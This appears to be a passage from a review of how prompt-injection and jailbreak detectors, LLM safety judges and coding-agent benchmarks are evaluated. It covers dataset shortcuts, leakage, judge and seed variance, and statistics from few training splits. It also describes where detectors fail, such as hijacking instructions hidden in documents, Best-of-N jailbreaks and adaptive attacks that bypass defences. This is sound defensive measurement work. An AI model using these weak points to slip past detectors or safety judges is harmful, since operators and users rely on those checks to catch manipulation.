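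Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the model's raw activity. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time.

He then looked for features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset. If leaving out any one dataset at least halved a feature's weight in the classifier, he counted the feature as a shortcut. Of the 50 most influential features, 28% were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 44% for Gemma-3-27B. The Llama figure ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

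The evidence that these shortcuts cause the gap is weak. Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed the average AUC on the mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, and Fomin does not claim that they are the cause. Attacks from a recognisably different source are also not necessarily harder to detect. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas trained a classifier to distinguish the attacks in a familiar dataset from those in three new test sets. The classifier separated them almost perfectly each time (AUC 0.99 to 1.00), even when the new set contained jailbreaks that the detectors caught easily.

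Biswas trained a detector on direct injections and ran it on emails and tables. It flagged nearly every document, harmless or not, which clearly showed that it had learned to recognise the source of its data. He dropped it and used published detectors instead.

Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap. The table gives the change in aggregate LODO accuracy for each. All the experiments used Llama-3.1-8B except the removal of shortcut features, which used Gemma-3-27B.

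| Method | Change (points) |
| --- | --- |
| Weight datasets inversely to their size | −1.0 |
| Weight datasets inversely to the square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance the two classes | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Train the detector to hide which dataset a prompt came from | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Remove the shortcut features | +0.7 |

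None of the changes comes close to the size of the gap. Training the detector to hide the dataset gave unstable results across seeds, and Fomin says he did not search its settings exhaustively. Removing the directions that identify a dataset was the most informative failure. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the identifying directions must also help to identify attacks. Removing the identifying directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent.

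### Related prompts in training and test sets

Near-copies of training prompts in the test set can inflate scores as well.

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) has a main collection of 35,000 prompts, many of them paraphrases written by a language model. To keep related prompts from appearing in both training and test data, Shire and Kim put each original prompt in the same partition as all its paraphrases and disguised variants. They then froze the splits and published a checksum for the files, so other researchers can confirm that they are using identical test sets.

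This rule does not make the in-distribution test fully realistic. Shire and Kim's DeBERTa detector had an F1 of 0.997 on test prompts derived from templates and 0.983 on those from real sources. They treat the second figure as the main one because template text is more uniform and therefore easier to classify.

Goehausen and Sousa take a less strict approach, using grouped folds only to check their row-by-row results. They do not report how much the two sets of results differ, so the size of the leakage is unknown. They also acknowledge that their near-duplicate search would miss duplicates that are heavily paraphrased or in another language.

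Another of their leakage checks cannot detect leakage. They shuffled the labels and scored the detector's existing predictions against them, which gave an AUC of 0.51. Predictions made before the shuffle will match the shuffled labels only by chance, whether or not the training data leaked. Retraining the detector on shuffled labels would be a real test, and their software supports it, but they did not include it in their routine checks.

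The paper reports a pooled F1 of 97.4% at an FPR of 1% for its authors' product, Gate, with one threshold for all 16 benchmarks. F1 was 99.7% on two of the benchmarks, 80.2% on BIPIA and 74.6% on ILION-Bench, which has an unusual role-playing structure. ILION-Bench was again well below the average in the LODO run.

Gate also ranked first on eight benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. In each fold, Gate had trained on about four fifths of the prompts in every benchmark, while the competitors' published scores may come from systems that had trained on none of them. Fomin's results suggest that training on data from the test source can raise a score by 20 points or more. Goehausen and Sousa also have a commercial interest in the ranking.

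Holding out a whole dataset does not remove every overlap with the training data. Fomin found that 10.5% of prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them benign. When one of the two datasets is held out, the copy in the other stays in training. The low false-alarm rates on sets such as Dolly may therefore slightly understate the true rates.

### Five seeds on purpose-built tests

Alongside the main test set, Shire and Kim built five stress sets with 8,172 prompts in total. Three are especially useful for measuring the effect of a new environment:

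- The hard-benign set has 1,472 harmless prompts about security, AI systems or instructions. They took 872 from public collections and wrote the other 600.
- The domain-shift set has attacks and benign text from medicine, law, finance and programming.
- The structural-shift set wraps prompts in a data format, buries them in other text or adds a prefix that resembles a system instruction.

Each detector was trained with five seeds on one frozen split, so the ± values below measure only the variation between training seeds. All results use a threshold of 0.5.

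| | TF-IDF | DistilBERT | DeBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution F1 | 0.966 | 0.983 ± 0.002 | 0.988 ± 0.001 |
| In-distribution FPR | 0.051 | 0.025 ± 0.005 | 0.012 ± 0.001 |
| Domain-shift F1 | 0.951 | 0.889 ± 0.021 | 0.960 ± 0.010 |
| Hard-benign FPR, public prompts | 0.462 | 0.461 ± 0.064 | 0.314 ± 0.053 |
| Structural-shift FPR | 0.792 | 0.783 ± 0.096 | 0.811 ± 0.062 |

TF-IDF has no ± values because its logistic regression reached the same solution with every seed. For DeBERTa, switching from ordinary benign prompts to the public security prompts raised the FPR by 30 points, about six times the seed SD on the security prompts, so the test environment matters more here than the seed. The seed also matters more on the security prompts than on the ordinary ones, with an SD about forty times as large.

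An average over a stress set can hide that a model misses attacks in one domain and raises false alarms in another. DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks in medicine, law and finance but only 43.5% in programming. Its false alarms were concentrated in law, where the false positive rate was 25.4%, with a standard deviation of 19.8 points across seeds.

Like Fomin's, the bootstrap interval for DeBERTa's FPR on the public security prompts (0.288 to 0.342) is too narrow because the bootstrap resamples test prompts and leaves out variation between seeds. An interval based on the five seeds would run from about 0.25 to 0.38.

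The source of a stress test can also determine whether a fix appears to work. After Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security vocabulary to the training data, DeBERTa's false positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the 600 hard-benign prompts they had written themselves, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the 872 public prompts.

### One threshold on new sources

Biswas changed only the test data. He set the threshold of each of three published detectors to give a 1% FPR on Deepset's benign prompts, and kept that threshold for every other test. The table gives the share of attacks each detector missed. Prompt Guard 2 comes in two sizes, with 86 and 22 million parameters.

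| Attacks | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct injections (Deepset) | 0.548 | 0.532 | 0.837 |
| Scams and misinformation in documents | 0.650 | 0.217 | 0.900 |
| Hijacking instructions in documents | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.967 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.136 | 0.010 | 0.083 |

A hijacking instruction changes what the model does without adding anything harmful, for example by making it reply in code. All three detectors missed most of these attacks. They missed far fewer jailbreaks than direct injections, even though their thresholds came from the direct-injection dataset, so attacks from a new source are not always harder to detect.

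The false positive rate (FPR) also changed with the source. ProtectAI's FPR rose from 1% on Deepset to 40% on harmless documents and 46% on NotInject. The 1% target was imprecise because it corresponded to only about four of Deepset's 399 benign prompts.

A high miss rate can come from a badly placed threshold or from a detector whose scores do not separate the classes, and these problems need different remedies. ProtectAI had an AUC of 0.42 on the hijacking instructions, which is worse than guessing. When Biswas reset its threshold to give a 1% FPR on the new documents, it missed 99% of the attacks. Biswas also used a language model as a detector. It had an AUC of 0.91 on the same attacks but missed 80.5% of them at its frozen threshold. Its FPR was only 0.1%, so a lower threshold could catch more attacks.

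The study's main finding is that detectors classified the attacks they missed as benign with an average confidence of 0.99 or more on every source. This is partly due to the low thresholds. With a threshold of 0.004, a detector misses an attack only if its confidence that the prompt is benign exceeds 0.996. Biswas acknowledges this and adds that most missed attacks scored well below the threshold. Even so, the similar confidence across sources is weak evidence that the environment has no effect on confidence.

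### Several differences at once

Suppose a detector does worse on r1char9 attacks with NotInject benign prompts than on HarmBench attacks with Alpaca benign prompts. The r1char9 attacks may be harder to recognise, or the NotInject prompts may look more like attacks. Testing the detector on each attack source paired with each benign source would separate these explanations. The TPRs at 5% FPR below are invented.

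| | Alpaca benign prompts | NotInject benign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench attacks | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| r1char9 attacks | 0.90 | 0.45 |

A study with only the two original regimes would report scores of 0.60 and 0.45, a modest drop of 0.15. The full table shows that changing the attacks raises the score by 0.25 to 0.30 and changing the benign prompts lowers it by 0.40 to 0.45, so two large effects partly cancel. Researchers can compute the extra cells from the risk scores they already have, without retraining or new prompts.

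Class balance can change some scores even if the detector's TPR and FPR stay the same. A detector with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% has a macro-F1 of 0.85 when half the prompts are attacks and 0.69 when 5% are. ROC-AUC and TPR at fixed FPR do not depend on class balance, so they are better suited to comparing regimes.

Length is harder to separate from content, because an injection in a document is longer than the same instruction alone. Biswas separated them in a controlled experiment. ProtectAI gave harmless-sounding hijacking instructions an average attack probability of 0.523 when they stood alone and 0.070 inside a document. When he surrounded the instructions with 600 characters of text, the probability was 0.007 if the text was a coherent document and 0.600 if it was meaningless padding. The coherent text must therefore be responsible for the drop, since the same length of padding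 did not cause one.

Shire and Kim compared existing prompts instead of constructing new ones. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the public security prompts that had an instruction-like form, such as "act as a...", and 25% of the others. The false positive rate still varied by collection after they accounted for this form. It was 37% on prompts from LMSYS, 18% on OpenAssistant and 5% on Dolly. The training data included paraphrases from OpenAssistant and Dolly, while LMSYS was new, so familiarity could partly explain the remaining difference.

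The rise in FPR from 1% on ordinary prompts to 31% on hard-benign prompts may combine the effects of topic, form and rewriting. A language model had rewritten every benign prompt from the public collections in the main dataset, whereas the public hard-benign prompts appear to be original text. Running the detectors on unaltered prompts about ordinary topics would help to separate these effects.

The definition of an attack also varies between datasets. Biswas excluded BIPIA instructions such as a request to recommend a book, because a detector is arguably right to let them through. Fomin mentions no such filter, so some of his probe's errors on BIPIA may be due to debatable labels.

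### Public datasets, real traffic and adaptive attackers

All these results come from public datasets, which are not a sample of the prompts a deployed detector receives. Fomin accepts this and says that LODO could therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If the datasets were built in similar ways, he expects it to understate the drop in deployment. He recommends choosing datasets that cover different kinds of attack and formatting, and using the dataset classifier to check that they differ. These steps make the test more varied but not more representative of the prompts seen in deployment.

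Shire and Kim reply that their stress sets are meant to expose false alarms, not to estimate how common they are. To estimate that, an operator would need to know how much of the application's traffic resembles each set. DeBERTa's overall false positive rate would be about 1.8% if 2% of benign prompts resembled the public security prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, and about 7.3% if 20% did. The share of its alarms that are real attacks also depends on how common attacks are. At the same operating point, that share would fall from 89% when one prompt in ten is an attack to 7% when one in a thousand is.

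Goehausen and Sousa limit their claims to the public benchmarks and the version of Gate they tested. The deployed version is also trained on internal data, so its results may differ. The limit is reasonable, but it leaves customers without a measurement of the product they would use.

The other objection is that an attacker can watch what a detector blocks and change the attack, while a public dataset stays the same. Fomin calls LODO and adversarial testing complementary and warns that a small LODO gap does not guarantee safety. Shire and Kim restrict their study to attackers who get no feedback. Goehausen and Sousa do not test attackers who optimise against Gate and leave that for future work. Still, a large drop on static data shows that the detector fails even when nobody is trying to evade it.

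## What else varies when a language model or an agent is tested directly?

A jailbreak benchmark usually attacks a language model that has already been trained. The researchers draw no training split, so when they rerun the benchmark, only the evaluation environment can change. From ten runs, they can estimate how much the score depends on the model's random choice of words or on the judge, but not what the score would have been if the developer had trained the model on other data or with another seed. Training variance enters only when somebody retrains part of the system, such as a detector in front of the model or, as in the HARC experiments, the model itself.

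Six things can still change between runs:

| Source | What changes | How to hold it fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output sampling | The model's answer to the same prompt | Save the answers and reuse them |
| Attack generation | The attack text, if software or another model writes it | Generate the attacks once and save them |
| Prompt wording | The instructions around the attack | Use one template |
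| Judge | The verdict on the same answer | Use one judge, version and judge prompt |
| Tool responses | What a search, mailbox or database returns to an agent | Replay recorded responses |
| Task state | The files, accounts and messages in a simulated task | Restore the same snapshot before each run |

Researchers can isolate one source of variance by saving the output of the step before it. Suppose they save 500 answers and have the judge grade the same answers five times. Any variance between the five runs then comes from the judge's inconsistency. If they instead have the model answer the same attacks five times, the variance comes from both output sampling and the judge. Subtracting the first variance from the second leaves the part due to sampling. Generating new attacks each time would add a third source.

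### Three sampling seeds on a fixed checkpoint

A maths study separates sampling from training more cleanly than the security studies so far. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026) trained small language models on maths problems without an answer key, using a model's own most frequent answer as a guide. They then tested finished checkpoints under three sampling seeds each, on competition problems from AMC (83 problems) and AIME 2024 (30 problems). Each score is the percentage of correct answers over 32 tries per problem.

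| Checkpoint and test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, AMC | 66.0 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 0.8 |
| Trained on AMC, AMC | 76.5 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 0.2 |
| Original model, AIME | 32.5 | 33.5 | 34.0 | 0.8 |
| Trained on AIME, AIME | 44.6 | 46.5 | 44.2 | 1.2 |
| Trained on a larger pool, AIME | 41.7 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 0.7 |

Because the weights and problems stay the same, training cannot contribute to these SDs. In a separate experiment, Gkountouras and colleagues repeated the training three times on AMC and got scores of 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8. They report an SD of 0.3, but they seem to have divided by the number of runs here and by one less than that in the table above. Using the table's method, the SD is 0.4. On AIME, the original training run and three repeats ranged from 42.6 to 46.2, with an SD of 1.7.

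The training figures also include sampling noise, because each retrained model produces new answers. Subtracting the sampling variance on AIME (1.2²) from the total (1.7²) leaves an SD of a little over one point for training, about the same as for sampling. This estimate is rough because each figure comes from three or four runs.

The choice of problems adds more uncertainty than either. Training raised the AMC score by 10.5 points, with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 15.6 when Gkountouras and colleagues resampled the 83 problems.

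These figures do not carry over to attack success rates. Averaging 32 independent answers per problem divides the sampling SD by √32, or about 5.7, so with one answer per problem, SDs of 0.2 to 0.8 points would become roughly 1 to 4.5 points. The sampling SD also depends on the success rate. With one try at each of 100 attacks, it is at most 1.4 points at a 2% success rate but can reach 5 points at 50%. Scoring differs too, because a program can check a maths answer against the correct one, while a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

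### Several tries at the same attack

Many safety studies examine one answer per prompt. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) tested one to five answers per prompt, using prompts from JailbreakBench and four small models: DistilGPT2, two versions of Qwen2.5 and a Gemma model. An attack counted as successful if any of the answers looked harmful. The success rate rose with the number of answers, and most of the increase came by the third. Luo and Gowda conclude that testing a single answer underestimates vulnerability and that about three answers are a practical compromise.

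If an attack counts as successful when at least one try works, extra tries can never lower the success rate. When each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 5%, that is 5% for one try, 14% for three, 23% for five and 99% for a hundred. The single-try rate is an unbiased estimate of how often one try works, but it underestimates what a persistent attacker can achieve. Two success rates are therefore comparable only if both studies allowed the same number of tries.

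Three answers may also be too few for other models. In the example with p = 5%, going from one try to three adds 9 percentage points and going to five adds another 8, so the curve has hardly begun to flatten. Luo and Gowda observed flattening, but they had little data. With three answers per prompt, they found 16 successes for DistilGPT2 and four for Gemma, and a count of four has a standard error of about two. They also used simple rules instead of human labels to decide which answers were harmful.

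The model under attack is a test condition for a detector that reads answers instead of prompts. Luo and Gowda trained such a detector on the smaller Qwen's answers and got a ROC-AUC of 0.95 on the larger Qwen's answers, but 0.52 on Gemma's. Because only four attacks on Gemma succeeded, the 0.52 has a standard error of roughly 0.15 and is weak evidence about how well the detector transfers.

### How much depends on the choice of judge

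*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) divides the variance of judged scores among questions, repeated answers, judges and a residual. Five language models answered each of the 80 two-turn questions in MT-Bench ten times, and the same five models graded every answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the variance components for a single score.

| Model that answered | Question | Repeated answer | Judge | Residual |
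| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.530 | 0.266 | 0.947 | 1.486 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.882 | 0.238 | 0.503 | 1.130 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.634 | 0.076 | 0.339 | 0.564 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.435 | 0.661 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.393 | 0.000 | 0.427 | 0.830 |

The judge accounts for 21% of the variance of a single GPT-5.2 score. It accounts for 96% of the variance of the benchmark average when one judge grades one answer per question:

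(0.634 + 0.076 + 0.564)/80 + 0.339 = 0.016 + 0.339

Averaging over 80 questions shrinks every variance term except the judge's, because the same judge grades all the answers. The judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance of the average for all five models. Generating more answers would therefore make the average look more precise but leave nearly all of this variance in place.

The choice of judge also changed the ranking, and three different models came first under different judges. Claude's grades put Gemini 2.7 points ahead of Qwen, while Qwen's own grades put the two level.

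Zhu and colleagues recommend rotating the judges, so that each grades the same number of answers and their average differences cancel. With five judge calls per question, a single randomly chosen judge ranked a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of simulated evaluations. Rotation reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls. Rotation brings the result closer to the panel's average, but it can't remove an error that all five judges share. MT-Bench also contains no attacks, so these shares are not shares of the variance in an attack success rate.

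### Judges of successful attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four widely used safety judges with human labels on answers to attacks. It uses 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, five attack methods and four open-weight models. Human labellers rated the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful.

On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many of the judges' accuracies were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Moving the threshold would not have helped much. For answers from Llama-3.1-8B, the ROC-AUC of one judge, JailJudge, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. When the researchers sent the harmful requests undisguised, the HarmBench judge classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers correctly, compared with 58% of Gemma-27B's.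 A difference in measured robustness between two models can therefore come partly from the judge.

The near-chance result applies only to answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers discarded the rest before any human labelling, which removed the plain refusals, probably the easiest answers to judge. The figures therefore describe a judge's accuracy on doubtful cases, not over a whole benchmark.

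An attack success rate still depends on which answers the judge flags as harmful. Human labellers rated 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled answers (22%) as harmful. (The paper prints 78% next to this count, but it appears to have swapped the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.) The researchers corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. In one comparison, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate of the attacks to the lowest.

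Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently of one another, the chance of at least one false success after 100 harmless answers is 63%. False positives could also explain some of the rise that Luo and Gowda saw with more answers, since they too counted an attack as successful after a single positive verdict. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Its precision correction can only lower a success rate, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT rated safe, and some of those may have been harmful.

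Agreement between judges did not reliably mean they were right. For several of the harmful requests, the four judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong, so rotating them would have produced a stable score with the same error.

### Repeating the same judge

*Jagged Judges* (2026) tested whether nine recent models, judging safety, toxicity and other texts, changed their verdicts when only irrelevant conditions changed. The researchers repeated the request ten times, added random strings to the instructions and swapped the order of two arguments. Each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts, averaged over the three tests. The rate on ordinary items may be lower, because the researchers picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain. These tests measure only consistency, and a consistent judge can still be wrong.

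Repeating one judge under one prompt measures only its decoding noise. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, shows that common reliability statistics don't isolate the judge's contribution either. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 short answers against checklists and got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong. KR-20, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. KR-20 mostly reflected how the answers and checklists were built. Isolating the judge's contribution requires correct labels or a design that varies the judge or its prompt.

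In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin used Llama-3.1-8B as a detector that needs no training, having it judge incoming prompts, and varied the judge's own prompt. The test set had 10,054 prompts from three datasets of indirect injections and three benign datasets.

| Judge prompt | Injections detected | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% |
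| Gives three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

The model and test prompts were the same in every row. Detection rose more than eightfold from the first prompt to the last, but the last prompt also flagged 91% of harmless emails from one dataset, which would make it unusable in practice. Mentioning indirect injection both raised detection and lowered false alarms, so strictness alone does not explain the differences. A fifth prompt asked the model to reason before deciding, but it produced no usable verdicts on the attacks because the model's output broke off too early.

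These four prompts give the judge different information and different roles, so the spread is probably much wider than paraphrases of one prompt would produce. Researchers who report results from a language-model judge need to publish the exact prompt, because it can affect the results as much as the choice of model.

### Repeated runs of agents

An agent takes many steps, and each depends on the ones before it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much this affects coding benchmarks. They combined three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. Temperature controls how freely a model departs from its most likely next token (a word or part of one). They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, or 60,000 attempts in all.

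The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, DeepSWE-preview on the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with an SD of 1.5 points. If two equally good agents with that SD were each run once, the difference between their scores would have an SD of 2.1 points, so a published gain of two or three points could easily be chance.

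More runs reduce this noise slowly. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a later study of coding agents, cites a power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues in which detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. Under the usual formula for comparing two averages, an 80% chance of detecting a gap δ at the 5% significance level requires about 15.7σ²/δ² runs per agent, where σ is the standard deviation across runs. With σ = 1.5 points, that is 8.8 runs for two points and 35.3 for one, which round up to the same numbers.

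The SD between runs, 1.5 points, measures only how much the score varies when the agent is rerun on these same 500 tasks. For an agent that solves 34.4% of them, the binomial standard error is 2.1 points, which also includes the chance involved in choosing the tasks. The SD between runs is lower because tasks that the agent always or never solves add nothing to it. If the tasks were a random sample, variation between runs would account for about half the variance of a single-run score and the choice of tasks for the other half.

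An agent's average score can be stable even when its results on many individual tasks vary between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent with an average score of 67.3 out of 100 and an SD of 0.94. Of the 32 test points, the agent passed 15 every time and failed one every time, while its results on the other 16 changed from run to run. About 60% of the variance in the overall score came from whether the agent's final result passed formal verification, and much less came from the judge's grades.

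In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted each of 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. Among the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once and only one all three times. The researchers chose one of the three runs because it was closest to their main result, which may have made the runs look more alike than usual. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) reports an extreme case from office software, in which the same model scored 0.80 and 0.10 on the same expense claim in separate runs.

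These tests measure ability, so their SDs are not estimates for attacks on agents. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs often diverge within the first few per cent of their tokens and then follow different strategies, and this probably happens during attacks too. If an attacker hides an instruction in an email, the agent may open that email in one run and never reach it in another. When an attack fails in a single run, the agent may have ignored the instruction or never seen it. A log of which documents the agent opened would distinguish the two cases.

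Recorded tool responses can remove only part of this variation, because the simulator has to generate a new response when the agent searches for something that isn't in the recording. Restoring the same files and accounts before each run prevents one attempt from changing the starting point of the next.

### Why the same seed can give different outputs

A seed fixes the random draws, but it does not guarantee that the model computes the same probabilities each time. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

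A server that processes many requests together may group the calculations differently depending on how many arrive at once. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, these differences can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier work that traces the problem to batching, floating-point precision, parallel processing and hardware-specific optimisation.

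In their experiments, setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most likely token, did not reduce the SD between runs for any of the six pairs of model and scaffold, and it rose for four of them. Qwen3-32B's score on R2E-Gym still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs. The setting also changed what they were measuring. DeepSWE-preview on their simpler scaffold solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero.

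When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can replace or withdraw a version without notice, so two runs a month apart may test different weights under the same name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out such models partly for this reason. Saving the outputs lets others check the scoring later, even if they can no longer reproduce the answers.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

All the sources of variation so far can be treated as draws that do not depend on the defence, but an adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the defence. According to *When Benchmarks Lie*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to bypass twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and they argue that static tests overstate robustness.

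A frozen test set measures how a defence handles attacks written without knowledge of that defence, so rerunning it cannot measure the risk from an attacker who adapts. Two detectors trained on different splits might both catch 90% of the attacks in the set, and an attacker with enough tries might still defeat both, using a different prompt for each. To measure that risk, researchers have to specify how many tries the attacker gets and what access it has to the defence, then repeat the whole search for a working prompt against each retrained version.

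## What can one split, or three, show about repeatability?

One split can show how well a particular trained detector performs, but not how much the score would change with different training data. Three splits can reveal large instability or confirm a large gap between two detectors, though they are too few to show that a score is stable.

### One split

Whether one split is enough depends on whether a claim is about a detector or the recipe that produced it. *Inference for the Generalization Error* (Nadeau and Bengio, 2000) drew this distinction for learning algorithms. A company that ships one set of weights can measure those weights on a large test set, since its customers won't use the other detectors its recipe might have produced. A researcher who says that fine-tuning DeBERTa gives a good detector is making a claim about the recipe. One split gives no estimate of split variance, because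 a standard deviation (SD) needs at least two results.

Rerunning the split under the same seed checks whether the code, data and software still produce the published number, so it does not supply the second result. Reproducing that number is harder than it sounds. Before measuring variance, Bouthillier and colleagues ran each of five seeds five times for every source of randomness, and also interrupted and resumed training. These checks uncovered many bugs. Results differed between graphics processors and between versions of PyTorch, the software library they used, and one of the five tasks never became fully repeatable.

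Identical results do not prove that the code is right, either. Dhar and colleagues cite work by Papi and colleagues on software bugs that persist even when results reproduce. For example, if a bug leaks test prompts into the training set, every run with the same seed will leak the same prompts.

In metrological terms, a rerun with the same seed comes close to a repeatability condition, while Akinrele and Gowda's redrawn splits are closer to what ISO calls intermediate conditions. A label such as "SD over three training splits from one pool" would avoid confusion by stating what changed.

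### Confidence intervals from three splits

If the scores from different splits are normally distributed, standard formulas show how far the true values could be from the observed ones. In the table, s is the observed SD.

| Splits | 95% interval for the true SD | 95% interval for the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.45s to 32s | ± 8.98s |
| 3 | 0.52s to 6.3s | ± 2.48s |
| 5 | 0.60s to 2.9s | ± 1.24s |
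| 10 | 0.69s to 1.8s | ± 0.72s |
| 30 | 0.80s to 1.3s | ± 0.37s |

A claim of stability depends on the upper end of the interval for the SD. RoBERTa's macro-F1 on the primary regime had an SD of only 0.027, but with three splits the true SD could be as high as 0.17.

Three splits reveal little about an unstable detector such as DeBERTa, whose detection rate on the hard-negative regime is 0.5998 ± 0.3689 at 5% FPR. The interval for the mean runs from −0.32 to 1.52, which includes every possible detection rate. The interval for the SD runs from 0.19 to 2.3, although the SD of a rate between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 0.5. These impossible values also show that the normal distribution fits badly here, and three results are too few to suggest a better one.

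Whatever the distribution, the highest and lowest of three numbers are between 1.73 and 2 SDs apart, so DeBERTa's best and worst splits differed by between 64 and 74 percentage points on identical test prompts. That gap is enough to refute a claim that the recipe gives repeatable results in that regime, but it does not show how often bad splits occur.

Three splits are also weak evidence that one detector is less stable than another. In a standard test comparing two SDs, each from three independent results, the larger must be at least 6.2 times the smaller for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. DeBERTa's SD on the hard-negative regime was only 3.5 times RoBERTa's and 3.7 times TF-IDF's, so the differences could be due to chance.

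Rare failures are easy to miss. If one split in five produced a useless detector, three splits would all look fine 51% of the time. Three good results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%. Showing at the same confidence that fewer than 10% of splits fail would take 29 splits without a failure, and a 5% limit would take 59.

### Comparing two detectors on the same splits

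On the primary regime, DeBERTa's mean macro-F1 was 0.003 higher than RoBERTa + IBVS's. If the two sets of runs were independent, the 95% interval for this gap would be about −0.08 to 0.09. But both detectors trained on the same three splits, so the runs were not independent, which can make the comparison more precise.

A paired comparison first subtracts one detector's score from the other's on each split, then takes the mean and SD of the three differences. If a split helps or hurts both detectors equally, its effect cancels. Bouthillier and colleagues strongly recommend pairing for this reason. (Their appendix gives the SD of an unpaired difference as the sum of the two SDs. For independent runs, it is the square root of the sum of their squares.)

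Akinrele and Gowda do not publish scores by split, so nobody else can calculate the paired differences. The published SDs still limit how much the differences could vary. The SD of the differences can be as small as the gap between the two detectors' SDs, if their scores rise and fall together across the splits, or as large as the sum, if one score rises whenever the other falls. The table gives the resulting 95% intervals for four comparisons.

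| Comparison | Gap | Interval if they move together | Interval if they move in opposite directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TF-IDF without flags over TF-IDF with flags, hard-negative, TPR at 5% FPR | 0.498 | ± 0.164 | ± 0.337 |
| RoBERTa + IBVS over DeBERTa, primary, TPR at 1% FPR | 0.119 | ± 0.054 | ± 0.074 |
| TF-IDF over DeBERTa, hard-negative, macro-F1 | 0.077 | ± 0.004 | ± 0.284 |
| DeBERTa over RoBERTa + IBVS, primary, macro-F1 | 0.003 | ± 0.030 | ± 0.177 |

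The first two gaps are larger than both of their intervals, so they remain significant however the splits are paired. The last gap is smaller than both of its intervals, and no set of per-split scores could make it significant.

The third gap matters most, because TF-IDF's lead on the hard-negative regime is the study's main example of a simple detector beating a transformer. TF-IDF might have led by 0.075 to 0.079 on every split, or it might equally have trailed by 0.04 on one split and led by 0.19 on another. Publishing six numbers, one for each detector on each split, would show which happened.

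These intervals are also not adjusted for the number of comparisons the study allows. Sixteen detectors form 120 pairs, so if all were equally good, about six pairs would differ significantly by chance on each metric and regime. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, would widen the interval from 2.48 to 28 SDs with three splits, and from 0.37 to 0.73 SDs with thirty. With three splits, almost no ranking of sixteen detectors could pass this test.

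Counting how many splits each detector wins avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it needs more splits. If two detectors are equally good, one of them will win all three splits 25% of the time. Winning every split is not significant at the 5% level until there are six splits, when the chance of this falls to 3%.

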